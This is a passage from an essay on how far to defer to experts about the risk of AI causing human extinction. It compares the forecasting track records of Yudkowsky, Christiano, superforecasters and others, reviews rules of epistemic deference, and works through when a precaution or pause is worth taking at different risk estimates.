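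Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organisation based on a school essay. He added that the old prediction is strikingly similar to the current one, since in both a new technology soon kills everyone. He is right that this makes the old prediction relevant, but it is one mistake from more than twenty years ago. Suppose it lowered a reader's confidence that Yudkowsky is reliable from 90% to 50%, which seems too much. Yudkowsky's 99% would then move the reader in the earlier example, who is at 10% after studying the arguments, to 12% instead of 18%.

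Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who cares more about an author's ideas than about calibration, said that cautious people often escape criticism of their track records because they have never made a big claim. For those who break new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also noted that some people publish their personal credences and others their all-things-considered ones. Someone who always moves towards the consensus before speaking will usually have a better record, even if their own reasoning is worse. If Yudkowsky publishes personal credences, a reader should expect more misses from him than from an equally good thinker who publishes all-things-considered ones.

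Gwern wanted Yudkowsky to get credit for being right early, since almost nobody else worried about AI in the 1990s and whole institutes do now. Garfinkel answered with an imaginary forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. Their shift toward the forecaster's view doesn't show that 50% was ever justified. Garfinkel added that one way to be early is to be overconfident and reach a conclusion before the evidence supports it. The economic forecasters Denrell and Fang studied showed a similar pattern.

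A pioneer may still have seen something that others missed. We can test this by comparing his forecasts with the numerical forecasts other people made on the same questions.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours to solve six hard problems. They discussed it in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

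They bet no money. Christiano proposed to count the result in bits, the unit of the logarithmic score:

credit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if none does = log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 1/8 bit

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems on the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to the company's announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The terms caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano explained on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, that he meant an AI built before the contest. The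 market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

The result was one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally could now give him twice Christiano's weight. Christiano first wrote this in the main text of his post, then moved it to a footnote and said that it would also be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

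Yudkowsky's success is also only weak evidence for his near-certainty about extinction. He was up to 84% sure that no AI would win gold, and he did better than Christiano because he was less sure of this than Christiano was. Other people did better still. Soon after the post appeared, one commenter bet the market down from 58% to 40%, and another gave 30%. A third thought that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%.

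The result also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had done. If one more problem had been hard, the models probably wouldn't have won gold. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%, and the models that won gold in 2025 didn't solve it.

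### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

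| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat each group's figure for the Olympiad as one person's forecast, the superforecasters get a logarithmic score of 5.4 and the experts 3.5 (lower is better). Yudkowsky's 16% would score 2.6 and Christiano's 8% would score 3.6, but we can't rank these two scores against the groups' because the tournament took place seven to eleven months later, and its participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, rather than whether it would do so on Christiano's terms.

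The last column of the table shows how strongly each result favours the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. They probably have much the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. If that one surprise explains all four, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better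 than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people who did well on the 38 questions were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't use participants' accuracy so far to choose between the worried and the unworried.

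Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging extinction risk. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so they may not have separated good forecasters from average ones very well. Only some were about AI. A weak measure of skill will show little correlation with anything, even if skill itself matters.

The superforecasters' misses on AI bear on one of their reasons for being calm. In the institute's later study of people who disagreed about AI, most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and they assumed that the world usually changes slowly, but AI has not changed slowly since then. An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023, had already shown the same problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters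 both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, superforecasters by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

### Confident sceptics and confident enthusiasts

A superforecaster who gives AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold is 97.7% sure that it won't happen. Forecasters who were nearly certain that AI would fail at something have had a poor record in recent years, especially in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the cognitive scientist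 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Both examples come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

LeCun has made similar mistakes. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. His errors about what they can learn weaken that reason for being calm about them. But he could be wrong about the limits of language models and still be right that people will manage to control whatever they build.

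Confident enthusiasts have been wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent predictions about AI. Of the five it had graded by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true.

| Who | What they predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI would make radiologists obsolete | 2021 |
| Elon Musk | AI would be smarter than any human | end of 2025 |
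| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI would write 90% of code | 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents would join the workforce | 2025 |

All four are misses in the ledger. Because the ledger selects for loud predictions, its success rate of one in five doesn't measure how often enthusiasts are right in general. But it does show that someone who worries about AI, as Hinton now does, can have made wrong predictions about it.

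Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared a larger set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He thinks that anyone who heard the leaders promise something within six months, and expected it in six to eighteen, would have done pretty well. If he is right, several of the misses in the table are errors of timing.

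Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was more than most people expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. Of his five formal forecasts with stated ranges, three have stayed within the range, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he predicted.

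Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favors his own view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports less dramatic errors. In its survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Todd also acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. People have predicted AI's slow effect on everyday life better than the fast growth of its abilities.

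Expert panels show a similar pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published the fluid-flow solution less than a year later. Spread evenly over the fifteen years, the 60% would give the first year only about 4%. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts were also far more conservative than AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

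### From capabilities to extinction

This record should make readers doubt anybody who is certain that superintelligence is many decades away. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if somebody built it, because nearly every resolved AI forecast is about what AI can do. Suppose a reader raises the chance of superintelligence by 2040 from 20% to 60% because sceptics keep underestimating AI. She can leave her estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone at 10%, and her overall risk still rises from 2% to 6%.

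Good forecasts of capabilities might still be indirect evidence about the danger. Someone who understands how AI systems work should be better at predicting both what they can do and what they will try to do. But Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for sharper tests of their disagreement and found hardly any. Christiano wrote that they also looked for things Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Christiano offered to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before any catastrophe, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the world ended.

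Yudkowsky's reluctance to give dates makes his record even shorter. A commenter on Garfinkel's post quotes Yudkowsky as calling it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" to name particular years. He may be right that a number would be less accurate than his intuition, but readers can't check the intuition, and he still asks them to take a very high probability of disaster seriously.

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so every such forecast that people have scored was wrong. This would be true even if the forecasters had excellent judgement and humanity had merely been lucky. People who predict survival, like LeCun, will have a perfect record as long as anyone is alive to check it. A long list of failed doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence against the next one than it seems. The list does show that people often make such predictions for poor reasons,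 which readers can confirm by examining the reasons given.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how accurate each kind of forecaster is. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend such records to questions about the distant future.

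Individual authors can also make their forecasts easier to check. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives two examples for each of five kinds of task, one that its author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one that she gave about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks. Ten predictions are enough to reveal a large error at those confidence levels, but not at 99%.

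More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the new results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the institute has begun to put old questions to its expert panel again in the meantime. Readers can then see which forecasters change their minds when AI surprises them, before the final outcome is known.

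## Rules proposed for deferring on AI risk

People who need to decide now what to believe about AI can't wait for the forecasts that resolve in 2030. Since 2017, several writers in and around effective altruism have proposed general rules for how far to defer in the meantime. They disagree about whose opinions should count, and about whether deferring should change what people believe or what they do.

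### An idealised consensus

The most demanding rule comes from *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017). Lewis thinks your credence in almost any claim should depend on the credences of your peers and of people who know more than you. Your own opinion should count for no more than any one peer's, however convincing you find your reasons.

Lewis starts from the equal-weight view of disagreement between two peers. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, and they have told each other all their reasons. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, says 60%, because over ten thousand such trees, averaging their estimates would give him smaller errors than favouring either person's. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own reliability as Oliver does, so Lewis concludes that they should also say 60%.

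The case for deferring is stronger when there are more peers, because if their errors are independent, the average of a hundred estimates has about a tenth of the typical error of one. When other people know far more than you do, your own opinion adds so little that you should simply adopt theirs. Lewis tells people to find the group that knows most about a question, believe what it agrees on, and have little confidence in any answer if the group disagrees.

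Under this rule, one expert who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 99% has little effect among ninety-nine who put it at 10%. A reader who found that expert's arguments overwhelming would still have to put the chance at about 11%.

Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, points out that someone who defers can follow a single person, whereas a modest person averages the views of many. Lewis complains that effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, are neither independent nor modest, because they tell outside experts that they are wrong and then defer to a few "thought leaders" of their own.

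Modesty is hard to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would generally have said that nobody was about to make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. On AI, a reader has to choose between machine learning researchers, whose median answer was 5%, and the safety specialists at the 2026 summit, whose median was 25%.

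Lewis suggests checking whether either group has persuaded the other, or splitting the question into parts for different experts. Astronomers who thought space travel infeasible agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could build a rocket that produced it. Likewise, a reader could ask AI researchers how soon superintelligence might arrive, alignment researchers whether anyone could control it, and diplomats whether a treaty would hold. But doing all this requires readers to make many judgements of their own, and Lewis admits that strong modesty works less well as these judgements multiply.

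He also proposes a test for people who think they have seen something the experts missed. They should predict what the experts would believe after hearing it, then publish it and find out. A sceptic could bet with them on the result, and the loser would pay an expert's fee for reading the argument. Yudkowsky has been running a version of this test for two decades. Many experts have come to take the danger seriously, but few put its probability near 99%. By this standard, his arguments are good evidence of a substantial risk but poor evidence of a near-certain one. A defender can say that the experts still don't understand his arguments, but nearly every maverick makes the same claim.

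One objection to modesty is that if everybody were modest, nobody would bother to discover anything. Lewis replies that people can base their research on their personal credence while admitting that they are probably wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who compares himself to a worker ant nudging his profession towards the truth, but says that if he became a dictator, he should put the profession's consensus into practice instead of his own view.

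### Evidence that modesty leaves out

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in the same year. He thinks it makes people disregard what they know about themselves. The modest person judges his own reliability only by how reliable people tend to be when they believe they reason well. He ignores more specific evidence, such as years spent practising ways to avoid bias, although under Bayes' theorem he should use all of his evidence.

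Two examples show what follows from ignoring it. People are asleep for about a third of their lives and rarely notice when they are dreaming, so if you consider only that you don't think you are dreaming, you should conclude you have about a one in three chance of being asleep right now. By the same reasoning, a real superintelligence would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since many patients have wrongly believed themselves far more intelligent than any human.

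Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone follows the rule consistently. He asked one advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. "No," the man replied. "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same to physicists about quantum mechanics. A person who decides for himself when to overrule the majority is relying on his own judgement.

Lewis has a better answer than "just no". He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because believers mostly don't reach their view independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. He puts the probability that cold fusion has ever happened at about one in 100,000. So his rule doesn't require people to go only by how many people hold a view, or to ignore evidence about who is reliable. A superintelligence could also show that it wasn't a patient by doing things no patient can do.

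Yudkowsky can fairly cite his knowledge of probability theory and his decades of work on AI as evidence that he isn't a crank. But these are not a reason to trust him over Christiano in this dispute, since Christiano has both and disagrees with him.

Yudkowsky also complains that modesty distracts people. He says anyone who thinks more about their own competence than about Japan's interest rates is focusing on the wrong thing. He believes an outsider could see that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake, and that modesty would have led them to look for reasons why the bank must be right. Lewis objects that Yudkowsky took his argument against the bank from a recognised authority, in which case he was choosing between experts rather than outdoing them.

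Yudkowsky does defer to some people, including his colleague Anna Salamon. He once spent a couple of months scripting a lesson about sunk costs (time and money already spent, which shouldn't affect a decision). Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought they should improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out.

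Readers could apply the same standard to him. To meet it, he would have to be right more than once in cases where the reader had understood his reasons and felt justified in rejecting them. Few readers have a history like that with any author. Aaronson, who says he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, comes close.

### Deferring to one's own circle

The economist Philip Trammell asks whether effective altruists are justified in trusting each other more than other people. He used to think they weren't, because trusting insiders more is how groups turn into echo chambers. But members know things that outsiders don't about how their group reached its opinions.

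Trammell first argues that someone's doubt about a view is evidence even if they haven't studied the arguments for it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky, and people often respond that Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. Trammell replies that Zuckerberg knows what Yudkowsky thinks and still isn't convinced. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone else, but they should still learn something from the fact that most people never thought it plausible enough to look into.

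Trammell's own rule depends on a small model. Half of a population are sceptics who start with a 33% credence in some claim, and half are enthusiasts who start with 50%. A researcher investigates the claim. Everyone knows that she has a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies raising a credence by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by as much, and an 80% chance of learning nothing. She ends up with a credence of 50%.

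The author may be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. A sceptical reader who doesn't know which should therefore move only a ninth of the 17 points from 33% to the author's 50%, to about 35%. A sceptical reader who knows that the author used to be a sceptic should move all the way to 50%, and one who knows that she was always an enthusiast should stay at 33%. Readers who know her history are therefore right to disagree with the general public, who don't.

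You may lean towards your circle's unusual opinion if you know its members started with ordinary views and changed them because of what they learned. If they held the opinion from the beginning, it deserves less weight than an outsider would give it. This resembles dividing out an author's starting credence, except that only insiders know the starting point.

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who defended Yudkowsky's mixed track record, objected that an unusual starting point can also earn trust. He argued that effective altruists are more open than most people to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that such possibilities keep coming true. Trammell answered that everyone can see how often this has happened, so anyone who gives it more weight than others do needs a reason to think the others are misjudging it.

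*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel's critical post, mentions that Yudkowsky has written about why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI. He first tried to build a superintelligence, and only later decided that his plans had neglected alignment. Under Trammell's rule, that change of mind counts in his favour. But his nanotechnology forecast suggests that he was inclined to expect such disasters from the start, and a reader should discount that part of his outlook.

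### Ideas, numbers and policies

In his reply to Garfinkel, Ngo also said that deference is mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, since there are far too many to examine, and that the exact credence matters much less. Ngo thinks that if Yudkowsky said 90% when he should say 45%, correcting the number would rarely change which grants to make, because a funder's estimate of what a grant will achieve is usually uncertain by more than a factor of two.

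Garfinkel answered that the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know how large the risk was. He said it would matter a great deal whether it was 5% or 99%. In his post, he warns that too high an estimate could lead people to neglect other dangers, make members of the community anxious, and make the community look like a cult to outsiders.

Rohin Shah, who works on alignment, illustrated the first of these with numbers. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is only useful if AI doesn't kill everyone. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, preventing the pandemic helps in one future in 10,000. At 95% it helps in one in 20, and below 50% it helps in more than half. People with such different credences could hardly agree on how to divide money between AI and pandemics.

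Ngo replied that nobody should borrow Yudkowsky's numbers one at a time. Anyone who adopts his estimate of how much AI matters, he said, should also adopt his low opinion of most safety research, which reduces the value of funding it. Ngo later gave an example of how averaging separate numbers can go wrong, in which you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000 and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100.

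averaging each number: 50% × $550 = $275

averaging the value of the whole plan: ($900 + $10) ÷ 2 = $455

He concludes that all-things-considered credences are a poor guide to action. Trammell responded that ordinary probability theory handles the example correctly if you treat the two numbers as correlated, since the plan is more likely to work in the cases where success is worth more. Trammell is right, and the example shows the danger of averaging the parts of an estimate separately.

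Ngo's alternative is to work out a complete policy from each worldview and then find a compromise between the policies. He compares the worldviews to delegates in a parliament, who get votes in proportion to how useful their advice seems and can use them on the decisions they care about most. If two worldviews favor different uses of a budget, each can get half. Half of the money usually does more than half of the good, because it goes to each worldview's best projects first.

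In the discussion of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, somebody objected that people should try to extract an adviser's reasoning instead of treating the adviser as a black box. Ngo answered that a person who collects high-level claims from Yudkowsky and from more hopeful researchers such as Christiano will soon hold contradictory beliefs that are very hard to reconcile. The policies that follow from each view may still be almost entirely compatible.

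This advice is useful for dividing up money or time, but Shah pointed out that lowering a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget, so people still have to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky. Some decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty, are also hard to split, although a government can sign a weaker treaty.

### When the number changes the decision

A few invented cases show how much depends on the credence. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of that risk, and the disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

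p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1

which is true whenever p is above 1%. A reader at 5% and a reader at 99% should both take it, and they have no need to settle their disagreement first.

Suppose a funder has a million dollars. Spending it on pandemics would prevent extinction by pandemic in two futures out of a million, but this helps only if AI doesn't kill everyone. Spending it on AI would prevent extinction by AI in one future out of a million. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone, the pandemic spending is worth 2 × (1 − p) and the AI spending is worth 1, so they are equal when p is 50%. The pandemic spending is worth 1.9 times as much as the AI spending when p is 5%, and the AI spending is worth 50 times as much as the pandemic spending when p is 99%.

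The argument over a pause in AI development falls between these two cases. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 1, and a long pause gives up 2% of this value but halves the risk.

build now: 1 − p

pause first: 0.98 × (1 − p/2)

Pausing is better if p is above about 4%. That threshold rises to about 17% if the pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, perhaps because some country would break the agreement.

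| Decision | Worth it if p is above | Reader at 5% | Reader at 25% | Reader at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cheap precaution | 1% | yes | yes | yes |
| Pause, if that halves the risk | 4% | yes | yes | yes |
| Pause, if that removes a tenth of the risk | 17% | no | yes | yes |
| Fund AI safety before pandemics | 50% | no | no | yes |

A drastic precaution therefore doesn't require near-certainty if it works well. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends this general position in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both views unreasonable and argues that uncertainty about something so important is enough to justify caution and research. Defenders of MIRI similarly argue that a critic who puts the chance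 of everyone dying at 50%, not 98%, hasn't given a reason to press ahead.

One could object that this reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginary disaster that was bad enough. That is a real problem for risks of one in a billion, but many AI researchers and safety specialists estimate the risk from AI at 5% or more. The objection also doesn't apply to the third row of the table, where the answer depends on how well a pause would work. If enforcing a pause could start a war, the threshold would be higher still, and the difference between 10% and 30% might change the answer.

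In these cases, deferring to confident reassurance changes more answers than deferring to confident alarm. A reader who puts the risk at 25% would change only the last of the four answers if she moved to 99% on Yudkowsky's authority, but the first three if she moved to 0.01% on LeCun's.

### Saying that one is deferring

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on decision theory for AI safety, wrote in November 2025 that people can't avoid deferring, because they need answers about vaccines, tariffs, socks and AI, and nobody has time to become an expert on all of them. But he had earlier warned, in *Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022), that people who borrow an opinion don't get the details behind it, so they can't tell what to do with it or when new evidence should change it. People also copy beliefs they have guessed from a leader's behaviour, which the leader may not hold.

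He proposes that people say when they are deferring. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would have explained how it might help people understand the design of AI systems. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He thinks the field spent too much effort on technical research and too little on persuading people not to build superintelligence, partly because so many members were following Yudkowsky without saying so. If they had said so, newcomers would have heard that Yudkowsky held a view, rather than that everyone did, and could have checked whether he actually held it.

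Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thought this was a poor example of unavoidable deference. Several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements had seemed obviously wrong to him at the time, and he had said so in writing. In his view, people planning careers in AI safety could have studied these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question could take a career to master, especially for a beginner, and that he had never recommended deferring to Yudkowsky.

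Dai's objection limits the rule but doesn't refute it. Admitting that you are deferring has almost no downside and would have helped even in the case he criticises, but it doesn't excuse you from examining a question you are about to spend ten years on. Another commenter worried that people would stop defending their views if they could just name the person they got them from. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should normally give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument they know for it.

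In 2026, a newcomer to the field described trying to decide what to believe about AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach or exceed human abilities. Experienced forecasters knew more but disagreed with each other, so the newcomer half-seriously considered choosing one by rolling a die and planning a career around that person's forecast. The usual advice to "form your own view" didn't help much, because hardly anyone means that a beginner should ignore every existing forecast and build a model from scratch. It was also unclear whether "defer to the experts" meant following a forecasting site, Yudkowsky, or a professor who had thought about timelines for twenty minutes.

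The newcomer decided that comparing forecasters' credentials had become a way to feel rigorous without thinking about AI, and that it was better to learn why the experts believed what they did before deferring to them. This probably won't make a beginner's estimate more accurate than the experts' average, but it lets them notice when new evidence undermines a forecast and keeps them from merely repeating someone else's opinion in the next survey. They can still use the experts' average for decisions in the meantime. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that researchers take experts' word mainly on what is worth investigating, which is close to Ngo's rule.

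### What authors owe their readers

Readers can't follow any of these rules well unless authors say what their numbers mean. An author who publishes a probability should say whether it is a personal or an all-things-considered credence. Lewis recommends publishing the personal one, to avoid double counting. That works for readers who know the distinction, but someone who reads "99.5%" in a newspaper will assume it is all-things-considered.

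It would be better to give both numbers. An author could write, "Based on my own reasoning, I think this is 98% likely, but because other people disagree, I would act as if it were 80% likely." If the two numbers are the same, the author should say so and explain why the disagreement doesn't change the number.

Authors also know what they have left out, which is a lot in Yudkowsky and Soares's case if Harms is right. They should say what kind of material it is, because readers can look up an argument published elsewhere but have to take an intuition on trust. They should also report how people who have seen the material reacted, particularly if it didn't persuade them.

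Institutions are tempted to hide such disagreement. A 1956 official US report on atomic radiation gave the public its experts' consensus on how many mutations various doses would cause, but left out how much they disagreed about related questions, apparently because admitting this might have damaged the panel's authority.

Finally, authors should say how much the text alone should change a reader's credence. A likelihood ratio is the most useful form for this, because readers start from different credences. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares thought that their book should triple the odds of its thesis. A reader at 5% would go to 14%, and one at 30% would go to 56%. The first reader's odds would have to rise by a further factor of about 120 to reach Soares's 95%, and she would know that this part depended on evidence she hadn't seen or on trust in the authors.

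At 14%, a reader already has reason to support the cheap precaution and the more effective of the two pauses, though people trying to warn the public may fear that such candour will make readers relax. Authors who offer reassurance have the same duties. LeCun's remark that catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid strike contains no argument, so a listener who adopts his confidence because of it is relying entirely on trust in him.
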